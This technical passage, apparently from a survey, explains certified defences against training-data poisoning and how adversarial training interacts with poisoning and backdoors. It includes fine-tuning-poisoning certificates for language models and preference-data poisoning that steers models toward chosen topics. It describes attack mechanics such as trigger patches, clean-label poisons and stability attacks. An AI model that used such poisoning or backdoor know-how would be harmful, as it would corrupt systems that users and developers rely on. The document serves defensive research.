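Some certificates come from randomised smoothing, in which the defender adds random noise and takes the most common answer. The technique began as a defence against evasion, where the defender adds noise to the input of a trained model. To defend against poisoning, the defender adds noise to the training data instead.

For label flips, the argument resembles group privacy. Suppose a developer with two classes flips each training label with probability 40% before training. Changing one of the original labels changes the probability of any particular noisy set of labels by a factor of at most 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and changing r labels changes it by a factor of at most 1.5^r. If models trained on these noisy labels give the wrong answer for an input 1% of the time, an attacker who flips nine labels can raise that to at most 38%, so most of the models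 are still right. With ten flips the bound is 58%, so the certificate covers only up to nine. More noise brings the factor closer to 1 but makes the labels less informative.

Rosenfeld and colleagues published certificates of this kind in 2020, using a sharper calculation. Taking the majority answer normally requires training many models, but they used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the result directly. Levine and Feizi report that this method certified the median CIFAR-10 image against 175 label flips, compared with 392 for their own. On MNIST, the Rosenfeld method's accuracy without an attack was below 60%.

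Bagging, which Jia and colleagues turned into a certified defence at about the same time as DPA, trains each model on a random sample of the data. Take a training set of 50,000 examples with 10 poisons, and samples of 1,000 drawn with replacement. The chance that a sample contains no poison is

(1 − 10/50,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.82.

At worst, the other 18% of models all switch to the rival, so the answer is safe if the winner leads by more than about 36 percentage points. DPA with 50 parts of 1,000 examples gives nearly the same figure, since 10 poisons can affect 20% of its models. But the bagging calculation averages over all possible samples, and a developer can train models on only some of them, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty.

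Both methods treat a model as lost if its data include even one poison. Rose and Oprea (2026), in *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, published in October 2026, improve on this for attackers who can make only small changes to each image. They combine bagging with random noise on the images, so that a slightly altered image may be hard to distinguish from the original. If a sample contains s poisons, each moved by a distance of at most ε, and the noise has standard deviation σ, the share of votes that can change is at most

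2Φ( ε√s / 2σ ) − 1,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The defender averages this over the number of poisons that a random sample might contain.

In the example above, with ε = 1 and σ = 0.5, the share of models that the attacker can turn falls from 18.1% to 12.7%. With ε = 2 it is 17.4%, hardly better than bagging alone. This fits the experiments on MNIST, where the noise helped considerably at ε = 1 and very little at ε = 2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing one pixel from black to white.

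Rose and Oprea also certify against backdoors, by adding noise to the test image as well. Their certified accuracy at telling the digit 1 from the digit 7 was over 45% with 2% of the training images poisoned. An earlier method, RAB, which adds noise to the images without sampling them, had no useful certificate beyond 0.5%. But a classifier that always answered "1" would have a certified accuracy of about 50%, because no poison could change its answers. Rose and Oprea had to train 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, the only two image collections in their tests.

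Rose and Oprea also describe attempts from 2025 and 2026 to certify other kinds of training. Sosnin and colleagues (2025) track every result that gradient-based training could reach if an attacker altered the data within given limits. Saxena and colleagues (2026) derive certificates for DP-SGD from the full trade-off between ε_DP and δ, instead of a single pair of values.

*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) aims to certify standard training without altering it. Its certificates are meant to be sound and complete, so that a model fails the test only if a successful attack exists. DPA and smoothing, by contrast, can fail to certify an answer that is safe. But an exact method has to represent the whole training run as a single optimisation problem, which probably limits it to small models.

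### Certificates for language models

A vote is harder to certify when the models generate text. A language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, so a poison that changes the first token can change all the later ones. An answer can also be phrased in many harmless ways, so a guarantee that poisoning cannot change any word may be stricter than a user needs.

Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, address the first problem by having the models vote on one token at a time and then all continue from the winning token. For the second problem, they add a certificate that an attacker cannot cause one particular harmful output. Suppose 20 models vote 12, 6 and 2 for three possible tokens, and the third would be harmful. Three poisons could produce a tie between the first two, so the answer is certified against only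 two poisons. But the attacker would need five poisons to bring the harmful token level with the leader at 7 votes each, so the certificate against that token covers four poisons.

In the study's largest experiment, researchers split 50,000 training examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each part to choose among 150 software tools. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to corrupt at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the system call a different valid tool. The maximum possible with 500 models is 250.

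The system chose the right tool only 67% of the time, up from 40% before fine-tuning, so many of its certified choices may have been wrong. Running the 500 models in sequence on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them in parallel would remove the delay but needs far more hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers, the models could share the earlier computation and were up to 5.9 times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate to 163.

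Certificates for ordinary conversation were much weaker. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies each of three small models, with one to four billion parameters, to prefer helpful and harmless answers. For the weakest model, plain voting certified the first token in 86% of answers against one poison, but in fewer than 10% against nine. Even with one poison, the certified part of an answer averaged only about six tokens. Certificates against a particular harmful answer were longer, covering 20 tokens or more with one poison.

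In practice, voting protected the models well beyond the certified limits. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to make the models bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration. The attack succeeded up to 49% of the time against a single model and at most 6% of the time against voting, and voting helped in every case they tried.

These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. Every copy starts from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor planted during pretraining could affect all the votes.

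### How much could any learner certify?

Every method has a limit. If a training set has only ten pictures of a rare road sign, an attacker who can delete ten examples can remove all of them. A learner with no other information about the sign can then only guess, so no method can certify a correct answer for it against ten deletions unless the learner's default guess happens to be correct.

The number of poisoned examples a partition-and-vote method can certify against depends on how much data each model needs. If a learner needs n examples to do the task well, a training set of N examples is enough for N/n good models, and the certificate can cover at most N/(2n) poisoned examples. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes an upper bound on the robustness of any learner. If the conjecture is true, DPA and Finite Aggregation come within a constant factor of that bound when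 they use the learner that needs the least data. Better voting schemes could then improve certificates by at most that factor, and larger gains would require more data or learners that need fewer examples.

This explains why the label-flip and tool-calling certificates are so large. Their models needed only 50 labels or 100 examples each because they started with features learned from other data. The proofs assume that the other data isn't poisoned, so the developer still has to trust whoever supplied it.

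More data helps this kind of defence. If n stays the same, a hundredfold increase in N allows a hundred times as many models and a certificate up to a hundred times as large, while the number of poisons in Souly and colleagues' simple backdoor stayed almost constant. But pretraining a language model requires a very large n. To certify a model against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 parts and a unanimous vote. Splitting the 260 billion tokens of Souly and colleagues' largest model 501 ways would leave about 520 million tokens per part. By the usual rule of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with 26 million parameters, whereas the original has 13 billion.

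## What does adding adversarial examples do, and why does it leave poisoning open?

Filters, differential privacy and voting limit what corrupted training data can do to a model. Adversarial training also changes how a model learns, but it assumes the training data are sound and aims to stop small changes to an input from fooling the trained model.

### Computing an adversarial example

An attacker who has a copy of the model can find adversarial examples with the same calculus that trains it, by keeping the parameters fixed and moving the pixels in whatever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, do this in a single step:

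x′ = x + ε · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x; θ̂), y ) )

Each pixel's value increases by ε if a higher value would raise the loss, and decreases by ε if a higher value would lower the loss. The perturbation budget here limits the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm of the change), so every pixel can change by the full ε at once.

For a linear model with score w·x, this step does as much harm as any change within the budget can. It shifts the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and that sum grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, the usual budget of 8/255 is about 3% of the range, yet the step shifts the score by about 96 times the size of an average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and would typically shift the score by less than twice the size of an average weight. Goodfellow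 and colleagues argue that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. One step with ε = 0.25 made a network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits.

In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so one long step may miss the worst point. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several shorter steps and recomputes the gradient after each:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign( ∇ₓ ℓ( f(x⁽ᵗ⁾; θ̂), y ) ) )

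Here α is the step size, and the projection Π pulls back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value. For CIFAR-10, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, starting from a random point within ε of the original image. PGD is not proven to find the worst change. But when they ran it on several images, from 100,000 random starting points around each, the final losses for each image were all close together. An attacker who also relies on gradients is therefore unlikely to find anything much worse.

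### Fixed examples and fresh ones

In the simplest form of adversarial example augmentation, the developer computes a fixed set of adversarial examples against a trained model, adds them to the training data with their correct labels, and trains again. The new model learns to handle those examples but has weaknesses of its own, which the old examples may not cover.

In tests by Mądry and colleagues, robustness depended heavily on which network was used to compute the perturbations. Their adversarially trained network classified 86.0% of the images correctly when seven-step perturbations were computed against an ordinary network of the same design, but only 50.0% when they were computed against the trained network itself. They also report that PGD could reliably find examples that fooled a model trained with an earlier method, which used examples computed against other networks.

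Adversarial training avoids the problem by computing new examples against the current model at every step. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean example and the loss on its one-step adversarial copy. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random changes of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, so the benefit depends mainly on the direction of the change.

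Mądry and colleagues trained on the perturbed copies alone. For a training set of n examples, their method looks for

θ̂ = the θ that minimises (1/n) · Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ).

When ε = 0, this is ordinary training. Otherwise, the inner maximum is an evasion attack on each training example, and the outer minimum fits the model to the altered examples. If the worst-case loss for an example is close to zero, no change within the budget can make the model get it wrong.

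Each training step handles the two parts in turn. PGD perturbs the examples in the batch while the parameters stay fixed, and the step then updates the parameters to reduce the loss on the perturbed examples. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions if the inner attack finds the true maximum. Neural networks meet neither condition exactly, but the worst-case loss fell steadily in the experiments.

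Replacing PGD with one gradient-sign step takes much less compute but can fail completely. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that networks trained this way on CIFAR-10 classified 61.58% of attacked images correctly at ε = 4. At ε = 16, they classified 74.61% of clean images correctly but 0.00% of attacked ones. A network can learn to handle the narrow set of changes that a single step produces while remaining just as easy to fool by other means.

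### Benefits and costs

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right after an attacker has altered them within the budget. Measuring it with a weak attack makes the figure too high. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 56.1% against one gradient-sign step and 45.8% against 20 steps of PGD. The drop can be larger for other kinds of defence. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, used adaptive attacks to cut one defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%.

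Many researchers now report results against AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench lists the 2017 method with a robust accuracy of 44.04% against AutoAttack at ε = 8, and a clean accuracy of 87.14%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 98 models the leaderboard listed for this setting. The most robust model had a robust accuracy of 75.28% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%.

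That model is among the newest in the comparison, which date from 2024, so a more recent one may have done better. Adversarial training accounts for most of that model's robustness. Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, started with an adversarially trained network that had a robust accuracy of 73.71% and gained the rest by suppressing small variations in its internal features.

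Even this model misclassifies about a quarter of attacked images. It also makes about 13 times as many errors on clean images as the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison, which has a clean accuracy of 99.5%. Some of that gap comes from differences in design. When Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the average loss of clean accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 17.5 on CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes. On handwritten digits, however, Goodfellow and colleagues found that adversarial training slightly reduced the error on clean images, from 0.94% to 0.84%.

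Training with seven PGD steps also takes roughly eight times as much computation, because each step adds another pass through the network for every batch. The network needs more capacity too. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up giving the same answer for every image.

Robustness on the training images can keep improving while robustness on new images gets worse. The usual remedy is more data. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) starts from a recipe that uses ten PGD steps and up to 50 million synthetic images, a thousand times the number in CIFAR-10's training set.

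Adversarial training protects a model only against the kind and size of change used in training. A digit-recognition network trained against changes of up to ε = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply when the changes were slightly larger. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests models with three measures of the size of a change and reports that testing with only one can hide serious failures.

### The two formulas side by side

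The poisoner's problem, as set out earlier, is to

choose P to minimise A( θ̂(P) ),

where A is the attacker's loss and θ̂(P) are the parameters that result from training on the clean data D together with the poisons P. If the developer switches to adversarial training, only the definition of θ̂(P) changes:

θ̂(P) = the θ that minimises the average of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x + δ; θ), y ) over D ∪ P.

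The poisons are still in the average, with the same weight as every other example, and the attacker still chooses them before training begins. The maximum is taken only over δ, while the example x and its label y come directly from the training set the attacker has corrupted.

A poisoned training set might contain a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labelled as a speed-limit sign. PGD searches for small changes to the image that make the network less likely to answer "speed limit", and the next training step teaches the network to answer "speed limit" despite them. This is how the method is designed to work, but here it trains the network to give the attacker's label to every image within ε of the poisoned one. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) states the assumption behind adversarial training, that every input within the budget keeps the label of the original.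 The training therefore helps only when the original label is right.

The budget is also a poor match for most triggers. An ℓ∞ budget allows tiny changes to every pixel, whereas a patch makes large changes to a few. Turning a black pixel white, much as the trigger in the *BadNets* digit experiment does, changes it by 255 levels, about 32 times the usual ε of 8. Raising ε to cover such a patch would not help, because every pixel could then change by that much. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what it showed.

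In targeted poisoning, the attacker does not change the input. The target, such as a photograph of a fish, is not in the training set, so the adversarial training formula does not include it. The formula rewards answers that stay the same near each training example, but a stable answer can still be wrong. An adversarially trained network might label the fish "dog" and keep that label after any change within the budget.

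Adding correctly labelled adversarial examples can itself be a poisoning attack. The poison in *Poison Frogs* is a correctly labelled dog that a clean network would classify as a fish, so adding it to the training data fits the definition of adversarial example augmentation. It is harmful because the attacker chose it to match one particular fish.

The same attack suggests how adversarial training might sometimes help. Some clean-label poisons rely on the same weaknesses as adversarial examples, so training that removes those weaknesses could make those poisons ineffective. Tao and colleagues prove such a result for availability poisoning. If every label is correct and no input has been changed by more than the defender's ε, each clean original lies within the region around its poisoned version that adversarial training covers. The worst-case loss on the poisoned data is therefore an upper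 bound on the ordinary loss on clean data. The proof does not apply to false labels or to changes larger than ε.

Defending against poisoning more generally requires a different inner problem. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) gives both formulas and proposes training against simulated poisons instead of altered test inputs.

### A backdoor that survives adversarial training

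The earlier two-coordinate example shows the problem precisely. The clean data are (1, 0), labelled +, and (−1, 0), labelled −, and the poison is (−1, 1), labelled +. The learner wants the shortest weight vector (w₁, w₂) that scores at least 1 on every + point and at most −1 on every − point. That vector was (1, 2), so adding 1 to the second coordinate of a negative point worked as a trigger.

Now suppose that the learner must achieve the same scores after the worst change of up to ε in each coordinate. For a linear classifier, that change costs

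s = ε( |w₁| + |w₂| ),

so the requirements become

clean points: w₁ − s ≥ 1
poison: −w₁ + w₂ − s ≥ 1.

The clean points require w₁ ≥ 1 + s. The poison then requires w₂ ≥ 1 + s + w₁, which is at least 2(1 + s). Together the weights add up to at least 3(1 + s), and putting this into the definition of s gives

s ≥ 3ε(1 + s), or equivalently (1 − 3ε)s ≥ 3ε.

If ε is below 1/3, dividing by 1 − 3ε shows that s is at least 3ε/(1 − 3ε), which makes 1 + s at least 1/(1 − 3ε). Neither weight can therefore be smaller than in

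(w₁, w₂) = ( 1/(1 − 3ε), 2/(1 − 3ε) ).

These weights meet every requirement exactly, so they are the shortest solution. With ε = 0.1, they are 1/0.7 and 2/0.7, or about 1.43 and 2.86.

| Training point | Label | Score | Worst score after changes of up to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | + | 1.43 | 1.00 |
| (−1, 0) | − | −1.43 | −1.00 |
| (−1, 1), the poison | + | 1.43 | 1.00 |

The classifier is fully robust on every training point, but the backdoor still works. Adding the trigger to a negative point (−a, 0) gives a score of (2 − a)/(1 − 3ε), which is positive whenever a is less than 2. The weights have grown, but their ratio is still 1 to 2, so the classifier classifies every input as it did without adversarial training.

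Fixed augmentation leads to the same weights. The adversarial copies computed against the original classifier are (0.9, −0.1), labelled +; (−0.9, 0.1), labelled −; and (−1.1, 0.9), labelled +. With the last copy, the defender has added a second poison to the training set.

When ε ≥ 1/3, no weights can satisfy (1 − 3ε)s ≥ 3ε, because the left side is zero or negative while the right side is positive.

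Adding a constant term to the score does not help either. Changes of 1/3 in each coordinate can move the two + points to (2/3, −1/3) and (−4/3, 2/3), and the − point to (−2/3, 1/3). The last position lies on the line between the other two, so any linear classifier that labels both of them + must also label it +. So no linear classifier can fit the poisoned set robustly when ε is 1/3 or more.

A learner that minimises its average loss then cannot fit every point robustly. Suppose that clean points vastly outnumber the poison and that the learner keeps the clean points robustly fitted. Each unit added to w₂ then changes the poison's worst score by (1 − 3ε)/(1 − ε), which is zero at ε = 1/3 and negative above it. From ε = 1/3 upwards, a larger w₂ doesn't help to fit the poison, so the learner leaves w₂ at zero and the backdoor disappears.

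The attacker can respond with a stronger trigger. If the poison is (−1, t) instead of (−1, 1), the same algebra gives a limit of t/(t + 2). Doubling the trigger to t = 2 raises the limit from 1/3 to 1/2, so adversarial training with ε = 0.4 would again leave the backdoor in place.

A more flexible model can keep the backdoor at larger budgets even without a stronger trigger. In the original example, the closest points with opposite labels are the poison and the negative point, which lie 1 apart, so a classifier with a curved boundary could fit all three points robustly for any ε below 1/2. Deep networks can represent such boundaries, though the example cannot show whether training would find one.

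### Why resisting poison does not stop evasion

A perfect defence against poisoning would give the developer the model that clean data would have produced, but that model would still be vulnerable to evasion. RobustBench includes an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, trained without adversarial examples, that classifies 94.78% of test images correctly when they are clean and 0.00% after an attack with ε = 8. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, an ordinary digit network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% after a single gradient-sign step with ε = 0.3.

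The certificates from partition-and-vote methods do not change this, because each covers one specific input and evasion replaces that input with a different one. Voting means an attacker has to fool many models, but Goodfellow and colleagues note that the same adversarial example often fools models trained on different subsets of the data, so one altered image could change many votes at once.

Differentially private training clips gradients with respect to the parameters, but this does not limit the gradients with respect to the input, which an evasion attacker uses. A defence can cover both poisoning and evasion, but it needs a separate mechanism for altered inputs, such as the noise that Rose and Oprea add to the test image.

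## Does adversarial training ever reduce poisoning?

Adversarial training reduces some kinds of poisoning, though it wasn't designed to. It works best against availability poisoning in which every label is correct and every change is small. Its effect on backdoors ranges from removing them to strengthening them, and depends mainly on whether the changes used in training can disturb the trigger.

### Small changes to correctly labelled images

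An attacker can leave every label unchanged and slightly alter the inputs, often across the whole training set, so that a model trained on them fails on ordinary inputs. The attacker may have a legitimate motive. For instance, a social media company could alter its users' photos so that any model trained on scraped copies is useless.

The upper bound that Tao and colleagues proved in 2021 limits the damage when the developer uses adversarial training. Let xᵢ be a clean training input with label yᵢ, and let x̂ᵢ = xᵢ + pᵢ be its poisoned version, where the attacker's change pᵢ has size at most a. The developer sees only x̂ᵢ, and trains with a budget ε that is at least as large as a. The proof has three steps:

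1. Adding δ = −pᵢ to x̂ᵢ restores the clean input. This change is no larger than ε, so the inner maximum of adversarial training includes it.
2. The worst change does at least as much harm as this one, so max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( f(x̂ᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ≥ ℓ( f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ ).
3. Averaging over all examples shows that the worst-case loss on the poisoned data (the adversarial risk) is at least as large as the ordinary loss on the clean data.

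For example, if a network correctly classifies 90% of its poisoned training images under every change within ε, it must also correctly classify at least 90% of the clean originals, which the developer has never seen. The proof assumes only that the attacker's changes stay within ε and that the labels are correct, so the bound holds for any attack that meets those conditions. Tao and colleagues state the theorem for whole distributions of data. They require the poisoned distribution to be within an ∞-Wasserstein distance of ε from the clean one, which means that each clean example can be paired with a poisoned example that has the same label and is at most ε away.

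If the developer sets ε much larger than a, the bound may be too loose to be useful. The bound also requires the true worst-case loss, but PGD finds only a lower estimate. It applies to the training examples, so accuracy on new inputs still depends on how well the network generalises, as Tao and colleagues acknowledge.

They tested six attacks on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network and ε = 8/255 of the pixel range. The table gives clean accuracy after ordinary and adversarial training.

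| What the attacker adds to each image | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.6% | 85.2% |
| Noise from a network trained to generate harmful changes | 15.8% | 82.8% |
| A change that makes a clean-trained network see another class | 15.7% | 84.2% |
| A change that makes the image easier to classify correctly | 61.4% | 86.7% |
| One misleading pattern shared by the whole class | 9.4% | 86.4% |
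| One helpful pattern shared by the whole class | 13.6% | 83.2% |
| One random pattern shared by the whole class | 10.1% | 84.6% |

Adversarial training on poisoned data gave accuracy within 2.4 percentage points of adversarial training on clean data, and in two cases the accuracy was higher. Most of the remaining gap to 94.6% is therefore the drop in accuracy that adversarial training usually causes. Training with random noise of the same size helped very little, with accuracy between 10.5% and 63.4%.

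The random patterns show how these attacks work. If every dog image carries one faint pattern and every cat image another, a network can fit the training set by using the patterns and ignoring the animals. It then has no basis for classifying a clean image, which has no added pattern. Generating the patterns took about six seconds, compared with more than five days for the attack that trains a network to produce its noise. But the random-pattern attack was less reliable and failed against one of the other network designs that Tao and colleagues tried.

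In practice, the defender may need a smaller budget than the theorem requires. In tests that measured changes by their straight-line length (the ℓ2 norm), the attacker's budget was 0.5, but the best defence budget ranged from about 0.1 to 0.4, depending on the attack.

### Adversarial examples as poison

Correctly labelled adversarial examples make powerful poisons when they replace the clean training data. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) trained a network on clean CIFAR-10 images and froze it. They then used 250 PGD steps, again with ε = 8/255, to turn every training image into an adversarial example against that network, and kept the original labels. A new 18-layer network trained on these images classified only 6.25% of clean test images correctly, below the 10% expected from guessing.

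Fowl and colleagues argue that a picture of a dog altered so that the frozen network classifies it as a cat contains faint features that help to recognise real cats. A new network trained on the picture with the label "dog" learns to treat those features as signs of a dog, and later misclassifies clean pictures of cats as dogs. To check this, they relabelled each poisoned image with the frozen network's wrong answer, and accuracy rose to 75.69%.

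The poisoned network fitted 99.99% of the altered images but got only about 6% of their clean originals right. The originals lie within ε of the training images, so the ones it got wrong are adversarial examples for this network. Adversarial training is designed to correct this kind of error, and it raised accuracy to 83.01%. Differentially private training reached 24.61%, and no other defence in the comparison got above 25%.

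That is still well below the 94.56% that ordinary training achieves on clean data. Fowl and colleagues consider adversarial training a poor remedy because of this loss of accuracy and the extra computation. The loss can be much larger on ImageNet. They cite a 50-layer network whose accuracy dropped from 76.13% to 47.91% under adversarial training, even without poison.

A small amount of clean data may work better than adversarial training. When Fowl and colleagues left 10% of the CIFAR-10 images clean, ordinary training on the mixture reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly more than adversarial training achieved on fully poisoned data. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different versions of the attack. Training on the clean 10% alone gave 82.30%, so adding the poisoned images helped a little. With 80% of the images clean, the poison lowered accuracy by only a quarter of a point.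 Adversarial training is therefore most useful against these attacks when nearly all the data is poisoned, as it might be if it all came from one source.

### Poisons aimed at adversarial training

An attacker who expects adversarial training can poison the training data to reduce the robustness it provides. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) call this a stability attack. It maintains or even improves accuracy on unaltered inputs, but makes the trained network easier to fool with altered ones.

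Their theory uses a simple two-class problem. Each input has one strong feature, whose average is +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and many weak features with averages of, say, +0.01 and −0.01. All features have the same amount of random noise. The best ordinary linear classifier weights each feature in proportion to its average. Adversarial training with budget ε in effect moves every average towards zero by ε, stopping at zero, before the classifier sets its weights. The table shows the averages for the positive class when the attacker and the defender each have a budget of 0.02.

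| Training data | Strong feature | Weak features | Strong, after adversarial training | Weak, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Shifted against the label | 0.98 | −0.01 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Shifted towards the label | 1.02 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

Shifting the features against the label does no lasting harm, because adversarial training removes the weak features anyway. Shifting them towards the label makes the data look easier to classify but cancels the effect of the defence. In the last row, the averages end up the same as those of clean data under ordinary training, so the classifier is just as fragile as an ordinary one. With 30,000 weak features and little noise, an evasion attacker with a budget of 0.02 can reduce its accuracy to below 1%.

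A defence budget of 0.03 would remove the weak features in this example. A budget of 2ε is always enough to give robustness against changes of size ε when the poisoner also had a budget of ε. This extends the reasoning in the 2021 proof. The poisoner moves an input by at most ε and the evasion attacker moves it by at most another ε, so the final input is at most 2ε from the poisoned training example.

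On CIFAR-10, the attack behaved much as the theory predicts. The poisons changed each image by up to 8/255, which made it easier for a slightly robust network to classify. After adversarial training at ε = 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 82.17% to 88.07%, but robust accuracy against AutoAttack fell from 46.99% to 35.44%. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the data had improved. Raising the defence budget to 14/255 restored robust accuracy to 48.63% but lowered clean accuracy to 80.00%.

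These figures are for an attacker who alters the entire training set. When 80% of the images were clean, robust accuracy against 20-step PGD was 50.56%, almost the same as the 50.63% when all of them were clean. The attack is therefore a greater concern for a developer who depends on one supplier than for one who mixes data from many.

### Backdoors: the kind of change matters

The first evidence on backdoors came from *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020), which reported that making a network more robust to adversarial examples made it more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. NeurIPS accepted the paper and published a meta-review with a narrower interpretation, in which robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and so tend to pick up triggers that appear consistently in one class. One of the published reviews called the paper's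 analysis of the causes too preliminary.

The narrower reading makes sense for clean-label backdoors, in which the attacker stamps a patch only onto images that already belong to the target class. An ordinary network can classify those images using many faint features, so it relies less on the patch. Adversarial training makes the faint features unreliable, but its tiny changes to each pixel cannot erase a bold patch, so the patch becomes more useful by comparison.

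Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, tested whether this depends on the changes used in training. Besides the usual bounded changes to pixel values, they tried spatial changes, which bend the image by slightly shifting its pixels. They used two triggers on CIFAR-10, a checkerboard patch three pixels wide and a faint Hello Kitty picture blended into the whole image.

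| Trigger | Changes used in training | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | None | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 12/255 | about 80% | 100% |
| Patch | Pixel values, up to 16/255 | about 70% | near 0% |
| Patch | Worst-case spatial | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Patch | Random spatial | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Blended picture | None | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Pixel values, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |
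| Blended picture | Random noise in pixel values | 86.9% | 56.9% |

For the patch, the attack's success rate rose with the pixel budget up to 12/255, consistent with Weng and colleagues' findings, then collapsed at 16/255. Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier study missed the effect of the budget. But the attack also succeeded 100% of the time under ordinary training in their comparison, so their results are stronger evidence that small pixel budgets fail to stop the patch attack than that they make it more successful.

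It is unclear why the backdoor disappears at 16/255. If the checkerboard is pure black and white, changes of that size leave its squares at least 223 of the 255 brightness levels apart, so they cannot have erased the pattern. The network also lost about a quarter of its clean accuracy at this setting, so few developers would choose it.

Spatial changes worked much better against the patch, probably because bending the image distorts the patch. They did little against the blended picture, and that attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. A small pixel budget nearly eliminated it. At similar clean accuracy, worst-case changes gave far lower attack success rates than random changes, so the benefit did not come merely from adding variety to the images.

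A developer does not know what trigger to expect, so Gao and colleagues combined spatial changes with pixel changes of up to 2/255. On CIFAR-10, the combined method reduced the average success rate of seven versions of four attacks from 97.2% to 2.4%, and none succeeded more than 6% of the time. Clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, the average success rate was 5.5%, but one blended trigger still worked 22.9% of the time, and clean accuracy fell from 75.9% to 56.2%.

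Anti-Backdoor Learning did much worse in the same comparison, with an average attack success rate of 61.2% on CIFAR-10, far higher than in its original tests. But Gao and colleagues poisoned less of the data than those tests did, 1% or 5%, and changed one of the method's settings, so the results are not strictly comparable. The closest competitor was Neural Attention Distillation, which repairs a trained network using a small clean dataset. It left an average attack success rate of 7.8% but kept 88.2% clean accuracy, so a developer who has trustworthy data might prefer it.

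Gao and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack, which used gradient matching to craft poisons against an adversarially trained network. It succeeded less than 3% of the time against training with pixel changes of up to 8/255. This is weak evidence of safety, because the attack succeeded only 48.7% of the time against an ordinary network, and they tested it against training with pixel changes alone, not against their combined method. A plain patch, made without such optimisation, defeated training with a larger pixel budget.

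A later journal version of *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* still concludes that the common kinds of perturbation work only for certain trigger patterns.

### High robust loss as a warning

Even when adversarial training does not produce a usable model, it may reveal that the data is poisoned. Manoj and Blum's reasoning is that clean and poisoned examples conflict. Suppose the training set contains ordinary 7s labelled "7" and other 7s stamped with a faint X and labelled "0". If the changes used in training include adding the X, a network that is robust on an ordinary 7 must still answer "7" when the X is added. But to fit the stamped images, it must answer "0" for 7s with the same X. It cannot do both, so the robust loss stays high, much as it did in the two-coordinate example once ε reached 1/3.

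Their theorem assumes that the learner knows the full set of possible triggers, that none of them changes an input's true label, and that the learner can minimise the robust loss over that set. The theorem also requires enough data and a class of robust losses with finite VC dimension. Under these conditions, the learner can either obtain a classifier that resists the backdoor or reject the training set as corrupt.

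Manoj and Blum tested the idea on handwritten digits, with an X in the top left corner as the trigger and "0" as the attacker's label. They trained with ε = 0.3 on pixel values from 0 to 1. In the table, robust loss is the share of training images that the network misclassifies after a PGD attack. The third column is a simple prediction that assumes the network learns none of the poisoned labels and misclassifies the other images at the same 9% rate as on clean data.

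| Poisoned share of training data | Robust loss | Predicted robust loss | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 5% | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0% |
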